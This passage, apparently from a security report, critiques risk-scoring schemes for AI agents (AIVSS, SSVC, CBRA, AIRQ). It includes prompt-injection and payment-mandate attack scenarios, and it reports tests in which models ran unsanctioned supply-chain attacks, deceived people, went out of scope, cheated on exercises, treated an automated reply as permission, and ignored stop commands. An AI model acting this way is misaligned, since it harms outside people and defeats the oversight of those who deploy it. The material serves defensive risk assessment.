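| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 | Low, High |

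The CVSS scores span 7.3 points and all four severity bands, while the AIVSS scores span 2.9 points and fall into two bands, with seven cases rated Critical and three rated High.

OWASP chose these scenarios to illustrate serious risks, so high scores are to be expected. An agent with few of the traits would score lower. With a factor sum of 2, for instance, the untraceability flaw would score 6.2. But OWASP gives no example of such an agent, or of one with defences. At a factor sum of 6.5, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated High under the default settings.

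Some of the factor ratings describe the flaw more than the agent. In the untraceability case, a programming error leaves gaps in the logs. The CVSS score is based on that error, and OWASP then gives a full point for Opacity because of the gaps. In the access control case, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. OWASP gives a full point for Persistence and calls the retained credentials "the core vulnerability in this scenario".

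Other ratings depend on the attack. OWASP rates Language 0 in the supply chain case because the attack works through code, even though the rubric bases this rating on how people control the agent. In the impersonation case, where an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, OWASP rates the traits of the attacker's deepfake system. OWASP's reporting format therefore stores a separate set of ten ratings for each vulnerability. A team that wanted to rank fifty agents would have to redo the ratings for every flaw, or depart from OWASP's practice by rating each agent once and reusing the result.

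### Restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw

OWASP's best argument for the formula is that a team can use the result to decide how to respond. When AARS is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises the team to reduce the agent's autonomy, limit its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. OWASP warns that only patching the flaw "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk".

In the goal manipulation case, a team could see from the breakdown that restricting tools wouldn't lower the score, because Tools is already 0. Limiting the assistant's memory to one session would reduce Persistence to 0.5 and the score from 7.1 to 6.7. Also requiring human approval for everything the assistant does would reduce the score to 6.3.

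However, the warning about patching follows from the formula and isn't evidence about real agents. If the team fixed the flaw completely and its CVSS score fell to 0, the formula would still give 6.3, because the same traits would add points in proportion to a larger gap between the CVSS score and 10. In practice, a team would remove the fixed flaw from its list, and the whole 7.1 would disappear.

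A better reason for the advice than the formula is that no patch makes a language model reliably ignore planted instructions, so limiting what the agent can do is often the only dependable remedy. But for an ordinary programming error, such as the missing logs, the team should fix the error, even though more than a third of that score comes from the agent's traits.

### Averages in version 0.5

OWASP used a simpler formula in version 0.5:

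AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

AARS was then the plain sum of the ten factors, with no mitigation factor. OWASP chose an equal average because it considered the flaw and the agent's traits equally important. Nine of the ten factors carried over to version 0.8 with little change, and the natural language factor replaced the tenth, goal-driven planning.

Averaging can make the agent score lower than the CVSS score. In version 0.5, OWASP gave the tool misuse case 8.7, which is High, although CVSS had rated the flaw Critical. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 would have scored 4.3 in an agent with none of the ten traits. That is hard to defend, because the flaw does as much damage in such an agent as in ordinary software.

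### Scoring an agent that can pay

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the main published test of version 0.5 on a real protocol. It analyses version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets shopping agents buy things for their users. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. A signature protects a mandate from later tampering, but it doesn't protect the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that the agent used to draft it.

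Aviv and colleagues considered five ways of deploying the protocol, ranging from one shopping agent dealing with one merchant agent to several agents sharing one tool server. They identified 48 threats and rated each one separately for every deployment in which it applied. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

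In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. One of several agents on the shopping side checks that the mandate matches the request, but a software update has changed its prompt so that it accepts deviations if the context seems to justify them. The merchant then claims in its catalogue that checkout may need authority to spend up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. The checking agent raises no warning, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80, with every signature valid.

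The attack requires all three weaknesses: the altered prompt, the misleading catalogue and the faulty price result. AIVSS scores them as three separate threats, so the score for each depends on an assumption about the other two. A team faces the same difficulty when it scores the mail assistant's tools one at a time.

Eight other assessors then rated samples of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the original severity band. This is encouraging, but the bands are wide enough that two assessors could disagree about several factors and still reach the same band. In version 0.5, one full factor changes the score by about half a point, and the Medium band covers three points. The assessors also had extra guidance from Aviv and colleagues, who allowed points for non-determinism only if a language model's decision helped the attack succeed.

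The choice of version can change the results more than the choice of assessor. In a threat called mandate replay, an attacker uses a valid mandate more than once. Aviv and colleagues give it a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0 for a single agent. The sum rises to 5.0 if several agents can use the mandate at the same time. The table applies both formulas to this threat and to another, in which an attacker plants misleading text before the user signs:

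| Threat | CVSS 4.0 score | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, High | 9.4, Critical |
| Mandate replay, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |
| Mandate replay, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7, Medium | 9.4, Critical |

The 0.8 scores are approximate because one factor has changed, but at a CVSS score of 8.9 a single factor can move the result by at most 0.11.

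In version 0.5, averaging lowered mandate replay from High to Medium because it had too few agent traits. Version 0.8 corrects this odd result but also removes most of the difference between the threats. The planted text scored almost a full point higher than replay by a single agent in version 0.5, but in version 0.8 the two are 0.1 apart and both Critical. A payment company that blocked everything scoring 7.0 or more would allow mandate replay under version 0.5 and block it under version 0.8, even if the protocol and the agents stayed the same.

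## Agent capability scores and decision tables that do not start from CVSS

OWASP's formula starts from the CVSS score of a vulnerability, so it can't rate an agent in which nobody has found one. A team deciding whether to approve the mail assistant often has no known vulnerability to score. Other schemes rate the agent itself, based on what it can do without approval, which systems it can reach and how much damage could follow. Some use a lookup table, some multiply ratings and some add them. The method affects which safeguards change the result.

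### Looking up an agent's level in a table

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method in which an analyst answers a few questions and follows the answers through a decision table to an action, not a number. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has drafted tables for the SSVC version of AIVSS. They are a staging draft, and parts of the text are still placeholders. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* sorts agents into three levels, which then serve as one input to the wider decision:

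| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Copilot | Heavily constrained, needs human oversight, has no right to execute code |
| Specialist | Has significant autonomy within one domain and can use powerful tools |
| Prime Mover | Has broad autonomy, can direct other systems, change its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure |

CERT/CC recommends assessing the level once for the whole system and again after major changes, rather than for each vulnerability. This approach would suit a team ranking fifty agents better than AIVSS, where OWASP rates the ten traits again for every flaw.

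The level depends on three ratings. Execution power is Constrained, Capable or High Leverage. Environment is Isolated, Connected or Pervasive, depending on the agent's memory, its work with other agents and how much outside events can change its behaviour. Predictability is Verifiable, Uncertain or Opaque, depending on how well people can trace and reproduce what the agent does.

Execution power has its own table, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power*, with four questions:

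| Question | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of action | Gated: cannot act without human approval | Scoped: acts alone in tightly bounded spaces | Free-Running: acts in live systems with no human in the loop |
| Tool use | Viewer: only reads and analyses | Operator: makes changes in a controlled environment, such as local files | Administrator: has full control, including of production systems |
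| Self-modification | Fixed: none | Tunable: can change its settings or prompts | Mutable: can change its own code |
| Goal-driven planning | Reactive: responds to immediate inputs | Assisted: plans ahead, but a person must execute or approve | Autonomous: plans and executes several steps alone |

CERT/CC lists all 81 combinations of answers in a table, but a short rule gives the same results. Execution power is High Leverage if at least two answers are at the highest level. It is Constrained if no answer is at the highest level and at most one is at the middle level. Every other combination is Capable.

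The same rule turns the three ratings into an impact level. Two ratings at the highest value make an agent a Prime Mover, and 16 of the 27 combinations produce a Specialist. The rule weights every rating equally, which can produce odd results. An agent with Constrained execution power is a Prime Mover if its environment is Pervasive and its behaviour Opaque, even though it may be unable to do most of what CERT/CC's description of a Prime Mover includes. The main advantage of a table is that its designers can make exceptions for particular combinations, but CERT/CC hasn't yet done so.

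### Rating an injection by what it achieves

Microsoft also uses a table, but it rates attacks and not agents. Microsoft (2023) introduced its AI categories as an addition to the severity ratings it already used for other software. For prompt injection, Microsoft considers what the attacker can achieve and whether the victim has to do anything:

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
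|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
| The same | One or more clicks | Important |
| Only influence the model's output | Not considered | A content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

The stranger's email to the mail assistant would be rated Critical because the assistant forwards the contracts without a click from the worker. If the worker had to approve each outgoing message, the theft would drop to Important. But the stranger could still get files deleted without a click, so the worst outcome would stay Critical until delete_file needed approval too.

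Microsoft's table is quick to use and avoids most of the disputes over CVSS metrics. However, it gives a lot of weight to a single click, which offers little protection if the victim has no reason to distrust the link. *Expert Insights' Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes (2026)* describes CVE-2026-42824, which let an attacker steal emails, security codes and confidential files after one click. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or Medium, citing the user interaction, while the security company Varonis called it critical. Microsoft had scored EchoLeak, which allowed a similar theft without a click, at 9.3.

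The table's ratings for prompt injection also don't depend on how sensitive the stolen data is. Microsoft does consider sensitivity for attacks that extract other users' inputs from a model, rating them Important if the inputs are confidential and Low if they are general or public.

### Multiplying four ratings

In November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released the Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA), which its council of chief information security officers had developed. An analyst using the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts by asking what the worst outcome would be if the system made a mistake or someone misused it. The analyst then rates four factors from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

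System risk = Criticality × Autonomy × Permission × Impact

| Factor | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A convenience | Affects customers or productivity, but has workable fallbacks | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
| Autonomy | Recommends actions for a person to take | Takes bounded actions with approvals or limits | Chains tools, launches jobs or adapts across sessions |
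| Permission | Narrow, read-only access to nonsensitive data | Targeted changes, or sensitive data behind strong barriers | Changes production systems, impersonates users or moves data between trust zones |
| Impact | Isolation and easy rollback limit any one event | Not defined | Damage spreads widely and is hard to reverse |

Scores run from 1 to 81 and determine how many of the more than 240 controls in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix an organisation should apply. A low-risk system needs a basic set, while a high-risk one needs nearly all the relevant controls.

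The document has errors that would confuse anyone trying to apply it. It mentions a five-point scale but prints a three-point one. Its high-risk example, an agent that changes access policies in production, has ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and a printed score of 48. The ratings multiply to 54, and no four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The preview, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), also gives the score as 48.

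CBRA also has no numerical cut-offs between Low, Medium and High risk. *ACRS*, a score from the software vendor Gamut, uses four very similar factors and does have cut-offs. Scores below 9 are Low, scores from 9 to just under 37 are Medium, and higher scores are High. If each factor is rated on three levels, only scores of 54 and 81 are High. An experimental agent that nobody depends on could have the highest ratings for autonomy, permission and impact and still score 27, which is Medium, even though it could wipe a production database.

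The Alliance prefers multiplying the factors because small improvements to permissions or approval steps can considerably reduce the total. Lowering any factor from High to Medium cuts the score by a third, and lowering one from Medium to Low cuts it by half. These proportions assume that High is three times as bad as Low, and the Alliance offers no measurements to support that.

The factors also overlap. The Alliance defines impact as the worst plausible harm given the permissions and autonomy the organisation has granted, so broader permissions can raise both the permission rating and the impact rating. The formula then multiplies the two increases.

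CBRA has no factor for how likely an agent is to fail. RiskRubric, another Cloud Security Alliance scheme, comes closer to measuring this. The Alliance is extending it to agents and plans to evaluate them on how they carry out whole tasks.

### An approval step in two schemes

Suppose the office worker's company first requires the worker to approve every message the assistant sends, and later requires approval for deletions too. CERT/CC's tables and CBRA respond to different steps:

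| Approval required for | Execution power (CERT/CC) | Impact level (CERT/CC) | CBRA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High Leverage | Specialist | 36 |
| send_mail | High Leverage | Specialist | 24 |
| send_mail and delete_file | Capable | Specialist | 24 |

Under CERT/CC's definitions, requiring approval only for send_mail doesn't change the assistant's ratings. It can still delete live files by itself, so its autonomy is still Free-Running and its planning still Autonomous. Its execution power stays at High Leverage because two answers at the highest value are enough for that rating. If deletions also need approval, autonomy becomes Gated and planning becomes Assisted, provided that reading and searching don't count as acting, and execution power falls to Capable.

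The assistant's impact level stays the same throughout because the table lists its environment as Connected and its predictability as Uncertain. An agent with those two ratings is a Specialist whatever its execution power. If the analyst rated predictability Opaque instead, the assistant would start as a Prime Mover and become a Specialist only at the last step.

In the table, CBRA's criticality and impact are both Medium because the assistant helps one worker and can damage one mailbox and one drive. Permission is High because the assistant sends mail under the worker's name and can move files outside the company. Requiring approval for send_mail lowers autonomy from High to Medium, which reduces the score by a third. The second approval has no further effect because the assistant still carries out the approved actions itself rather than only recommending them.

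Gamut's bands would put both CBRA scores in Medium. If the analyst rated impact High because deletions are permanent, the scores would be 54 and 36, and the first approval would move the assistant from High to Medium.

The Alliance gives a tightly sandboxed inbox assistant as an example of a low-risk agent. That assistant only sorts messages and drafts replies, and the user is likely to notice a bad draft. If an agent sends replies itself, the user can't catch a bad one first, so a team shouldn't give the same Low rating to every product sold as a mail assistant.

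### Adding up blast radius

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores 100 agents in ten classes on their attack surface, defences and blast radius, meaning the damage a compromised agent could do. Adversa AI, which led the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) project, calls the assessment independent in a press release, *AIRQ* (2026). People from other organisations did contribute, but Adversa AI sells security testing and protection for agents.

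Neelou and colleagues chose the agents for their market relevance and to cover all ten classes, so the percentages apply only to this list, not to agents in general. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated system built on AI models collects public evidence about each agent's default configuration and calculates the scores. People review anything the system flags and approve the final list.

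Blast radius is a weighted average of six ratings from 0 to 4, rescaled to run from 1 to 10:

| Factor | Weight | Condition for a rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 20% | Runs commands with administrator rights |
| Network access | 20% | Unrestricted, with no protection for internal services |
| File access | 15% | The full file system, including stored credentials |
| Credentials | 15% | Can reach SSH keys, cloud credentials or browser profiles |
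| Autonomous action | 15% | Acts alone, with no approval possible |
| Deployment | 15% | Can release software and change infrastructure |

Approval steps can lower two of these ratings. If an agent rated 4 for autonomous action is given approval gates, that rating falls to 2, which takes 0.75 points off the blast radius. If an agent that could release software directly now needs approval, its deployment rating falls from 3 to 2, which takes almost 0.4 points off the blast radius.

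AIRQ also has an overall score, where A is attack surface, B is blast radius and D is the total for defences, from 0 to 15:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

The score's risk bands are misleading because the score rises with blast radius, even though a higher score is supposed to mean that an organisation can safely adopt more of the agent's abilities. An agent with no defences and the maximum attack surface and blast radius scores 3.3, which Adversa AI labels High Risk. An equally undefended agent with the minimum for both scores 0.8 and gets the worse label, Critical Risk. Blast radius alone is a better measure of how much harm an agent could do than the overall score.

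### Does tool execution explain 76% of blast radius?

Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variance in blast radius between agents. They don't publish the calculation or specify how they measured tool execution.

Tool Execution, one of AIRQ's attack surface factors, covers running code, the scope of file access and the exposure of credentials. Three of the six blast radius factors cover the same things and carry half of the weight. If the six ratings varied independently and by the same amount, and Tool Execution exactly matched the combined contribution of those three, it would explain 50% of the variance in the blast radius score simply because of how Adversa AI chose its factors and weights.

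The ratings would have to rise and fall together to reach 76%. This pattern may be real, since agents that run code often have open network access and the right to deploy software. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that the agents form two groups, those that execute tools and those that don't. If the groups are distinct enough, any trait that separates them would explain much of the variance. The automated system could also have exaggerated the pattern by giving agents that looked powerful high ratings on everything.

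So the 76% probably reflects the scoring method as well as the agents. It isn't evidence about actual damage, because blast radius is itself a set of ratings. A better test would compare tool execution with only the network, autonomous action and deployment ratings, or with losses from real incidents.

Adversa AI's press release and SecurityWeek also state the claim more strongly. The press release omits the word "variance", and SecurityWeek reports that tool execution "accounts for 76% of blast radius". Under AIRQ's own weights, reducing code execution from the highest rating to none removes at most 2 points out of 10, but a reader of these versions could conclude that an agent would do three quarters less damage without tool execution.

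### One dangerous agent among ten

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has a product that monitors agents and scores each one by adding up points for the risks it detects. According to the company's *Risk Severity Calculations*, a Critical risk adds 100 points, a High risk 50, a Medium risk 25 and a Low risk 10. An agent with a total of 150 or more is Critical, 75 to 149 is High, 25 to 74 is Medium, and below 25 is Low.

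The total has no upper limit, so it can separate agents that would tie at the maximum CVSS score. But minor risks can outweigh a severe one. Fifteen Low risks make an agent Critical, while a single Critical risk makes it only High.

Some agents, called parents, direct the work of others, called children. The product scores a parent by adding the average score of its children to its own:

Parent score = own risk + average risk of the children

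Suppose a parent agent with no risks of its own directs one child that scores 200. The parent also scores 200 and is rated Critical. If the parent gains nine more children that score 0, the average child score falls to 20 and the parent's rating drops to Low. The dangerous child is unchanged, and the parent can still give it work. Using the highest child score instead of the average would keep the parent at 200.

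Palo Alto Networks scores a whole platform of agents with a weighted average in which a Critical agent counts 64 times as much as a Low one. A platform made up of the same ten children would score about 175 and be rated Critical.

Even this weighting can fail on a large platform. In one example from Palo Alto Networks' documentation, two Critical agents average 180 points and 300 Low agents have 10 points each. The documentation lists the result as 141.6 (High), but the company's formula gives 60.8 (Medium). Another example has the same kind of mistake, with a printed score of 135.0 where the formula gives 67.0. If the product follows the formula, its dashboard will show Medium where the documentation lists High.

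### Choosing between a sum, a product and a table

A sum works best when each risk adds harm of its own, but it works badly when the harm needs several conditions at once. The theft of the contracts, for example, needs all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Removing send_mail stops the assistant from emailing the contracts but lowers a sum by only one term. Adversa AI corrects for this by raising the sum of the attack surface factors to at least 4.8 out of 10 for any agent that meets all three conditions.

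Multiplication suits such cases better in principle, because a zero for any condition would make the product zero. But CBRA's lowest rating is 1, so removing a condition only reduces the score. A Low rating also reduces the score by the same proportion whether or not the harm depends on that factor, which is why the experimental agent that nobody relied on was rated Medium.

A table can express the conditions exactly. Three yes-or-no questions give eight rows, and the contracts can leak in only one of them. But a table for ten factors with three answers each would need 59,049 rows. CERT/CC keeps its tables small by combining answers in stages. Each stage discards detail, so the mail assistant can gain two approval steps and remain a Specialist.

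Small tables, each for a particular harm, seem the best choice for deciding on permissions. A team could use one table for leaks and another for deletions. If the leak table had a separate answer for a route that a person must approve, requiring approval for send_mail would change the leak result but not the deletion result.

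## Model behaviour and autonomy: what a score of permissions cannot show

The schemes described so far would give the mail assistant nearly the same score whichever language model ran it. To find out whether the model matters, a tester can give two models the same tools, permissions and task, and count how often each does something harmful. That rate is the model's propensity for the harm. If it differs a lot between models, a score of permissions leaves out information a security team needs.

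### The same tools with different models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared three OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI told each model only to complete a hacking exercise. Other language models simulated everything the tested model interacted with, so none of its actions reached the real world. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block harmful hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

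AISI looked for supply chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people will install. The exercise did not call for one, and the targets were outside its scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

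These rates are approximate. According to the technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI ran GPT-5.5 on fewer starting scenarios than the others. Some runs also used up their budget early in an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

An analyst scoring this agent's permissions would give the same answers for Astra as for Sol. The attack route, the accounts and the reachable systems are the same, and so are nearly all of AIVSS's ten traits. Yet Astra's rate of completed attacks is about 4.6 times Sol's. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one completed attack would be 97% with Astra and 48% with Sol. These figures don't apply to office work, because AISI built the test around a type of misbehaviour that had already occurred in hacking exercises.

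AISI also tried stricter instructions, which limited the exercise to a list of local systems. Even then, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Nothing enforces such an instruction, so it is not a permission.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an earlier hacking exercise, carried out on the live internet with seven models in July 2026. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

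| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The number of runs is a better guide than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol about 2% of the time. They weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

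The conditions also encouraged this behaviour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of scope, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people.

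Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. This is a good argument for restricting access first, since an agent that can't reach the internet can't harm anyone there. But access alone doesn't explain why nine runs with one model went wrong and none of the 44 runs with the five other models did. Those 44 runs also prove little about safety, because they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

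### Harm without an attacker

In both tests, the agents were trying to complete a task and nobody was attacking them. AISI regards the deception in the July runs as a by-product of that effort. Accidents can also happen in ordinary work. OWASP cites a December 2025 report in The Register that Google's coding platform had deleted a user's entire drive.

CVSS presumes an attacker. To score the lost drive under version 3.1, an analyst can rate the loss of integrity High but has to invent an attacker to answer the other questions:

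| Invented attacker | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger on the network | Network, Low complexity, no account, no user interaction | 7.5 |
| A person with an ordinary account on the machine, who needs the user's help | Local, Low complexity, Low privileges, user interaction Required | 5.0 |
| The user | No gain, because the user could already delete the files | 0.0 |

The user loses the same files in every row, so the differences come entirely from the analyst's invention.

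OWASP has no separate entry among its ten core risks for an agent that misbehaves on its own. In effect, it treats a rogue agent as the result of other failures. It lists weaknesses in an agent's reasoning or alignment as one of several causes of tool misuse. Under tool misuse, it also describes a rogue trading agent that misreads a prompt, makes unauthorised high-risk trades and ignores commands to stop. The title of this scenario refers to an "Inadequate or Absent Kill Switch".

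Scoring an agent's tools and permissions is a practical way to draw up a list of repairs, because a team can install a kill switch but can't patch a model's judgement. However, it gives analysts nowhere to record that one model misreads prompts more often than another.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for failures that need no attacker. Li and colleagues tested twelve models using real tools for work such as email, calendars and payments. They classify each task by how the danger enters (five ways) and what harm follows (seven kinds), which gives 35 possible combinations. The fifth way, "intrinsic failures", covers cases where the agent goes wrong because a task is ambiguous, underspecified or high-stakes. Only one of the seven earlier tests they compare with their own covers such failures.

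Their classification would help with the lost drive, because an analyst could rate the harm once and then consider separately whether it might come from a stranger's message, a compromised tool or a misunderstanding. CVSS combines both judgments in one number.

Even a score limited to permissions can be wrong if the agent has more access than its owner thinks. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An analyst scoring the intended setup would have had no reason to record harm to outside systems.

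### Three parts of autonomy

AIVSS gives autonomy a single rating based on whether a person approves the agent's actions and where the agent may act alone. It also matters how long the agent works between checks and how well it can chain steps or find another way when the obvious one fails.

| Part of autonomy | Who controls it | What AIVSS 0.8 records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before acting | The owner | The Autonomy factor |
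| Length of unattended work | The owner sets the limit, and the model determines how much gets done within it | Nothing; the Persistence factor covers memory, not time |
| Chaining steps and finding new routes | Mostly the model | Nothing directly |

The goal-driven planning factor, which OWASP dropped after version 0.5 but CERT/CC's draft tables keep, came closer to the last part.

An approval step works only if the software enforces it. In AISI's September test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even in some cases where its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. The other two models never asked, yet Astra completed the most attacks, so a team shouldn't treat a model's habit of asking for permission as a control.

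The middle AIVSS rating for autonomy, 0.5 for acting alone in a sandbox, can also mislead. In July, AISI ran its agents on isolated virtual machines, and none tried to break out. The sandbox protected only AISI's own systems, because the agents could still reach the internet, yet an analyst might have rated their autonomy at 0.5.

AISI's Zero Energy test shows how much models differ in their ability to find new routes. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network built for hacking exercises. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a route through the network's defences. AISI tested three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting from a machine with network access and no login credentials.

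Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

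The test was easier than a real attack because the network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, one standard Windows defence was off, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions limit how far the results apply to real companies, but they don't explain why Sol failed.

The same time limit on unattended work becomes weaker when a faster model arrives. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4. A company that stopped every agent after 24 hours would have interrupted at least half of the older model's runs before they succeeded, but the newer model's median run would have finished.

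AISI cites results that imply the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, if a company reviewed its agents once a year, models would be able to complete tasks about seven times as long by each new review. AISI also found that Mythos Preview reached the end of another of its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three.

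All these figures come from tests. AISI's analysis of 177,000 agent tools, which examined what tasks agents perform, offers evidence closer to ordinary use. Such a survey can show what agents are able to do, but not how much freedom they have while doing it. A company could measure that freedom by using its own logs to track how long each agent runs between human decisions, how often people refuse its requests, and what it tries after a refusal.

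### When a more capable model replaces an old one

Propensity is separate from capability, which determines how much harm a model could do with the tools it has. Capability therefore affects severity itself.

The Astra results give analysts grounds for counting administrative control of the research systems as a likely outcome of network access without login credentials, even though that access looks like a weak permission. Sol's results on Zero Energy gave them no such grounds. If an attacker could direct the model by the easiest route, all three impact ratings would be High and the CVSS 3.1 score would be 9.8. An analyst who had scored the same access with Sol in mind would have to raise the score, even though the company had changed only the model.

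A new model's capabilities don't all improve by the same amount, so a team can't simply add a fixed amount to every severity rating when one comes out. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, found that Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average in a set of long scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. In a separate set of shorter tasks, Astra's ability to evade detection was essentially unchanged.

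If a stranger takes control of the mail assistant's send_mail tool, a weak model might produce only a few clumsy messages, but a stronger one could read months of correspondence, copy the worker's style and refer to a real invoice in a forged payment request. The stronger model could justify raising the tool's integrity rating from Low to High, even though the tool and its permission stay the same.

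The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security reports that the centre's Peter Haigh cautioned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

It is hard to predict when a rating will become outdated. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. A team should therefore record the model and the date beside each severity rating, and rate the impact again when the model changes. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, it is safer to rate the impact for the most capable model the supplier offers.

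### The case for leaving behaviour out of the score

Many security specialists would object to putting any measure of propensity into a score of permissions, and they have good reasons.

Models change much faster than permissions do. A team might give an agent broad access because GPT-5.5 completed no supply chain attacks in AISI's test. If the team later switched to Sol and then to Astra, the agent would keep that access while the rate of completed attacks in the test rose from zero to 6.3% and then to 29.2%. A score based on the assumption that the model will misuse whatever it can reach doesn't depend on which model the team uses. It also gives the team a reason to remove access the agent doesn't need, however well the current model behaves.

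Tests may also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. Tests could overstate the risk if a model attacks because it believes nobody can be hurt, or understate it if the model behaves well because it suspects that someone is checking.

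A different test reverses the order of the two models, with Sol the more dangerous. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation of workplace tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. Astra's rate was nearly one in three in AISI's test and about one in 1,600 in this one. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so the order depends on the type of misbehaviour as well as on the test.

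*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about an OpenAI or Anthropic model's alignment from the workplace figures, which count flags on mundane tasks. An agent might behave well in thousands of routine jobs and badly in the rare one where the stakes are high.

General tests of rule-breaking don't fill the gap left by a permissions score. In July 2026, AISI measured how often five models cheated on its hacking exercises. It defined cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). The rates were close together, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and Sol at 12.6% (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). A team relying on these figures would have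 expected GPT-5.5 and Sol to behave alike, yet only Sol completed supply chain attacks in September.

Some problems appear only after deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had found it hard to test long-running, networked tasks in a short time.

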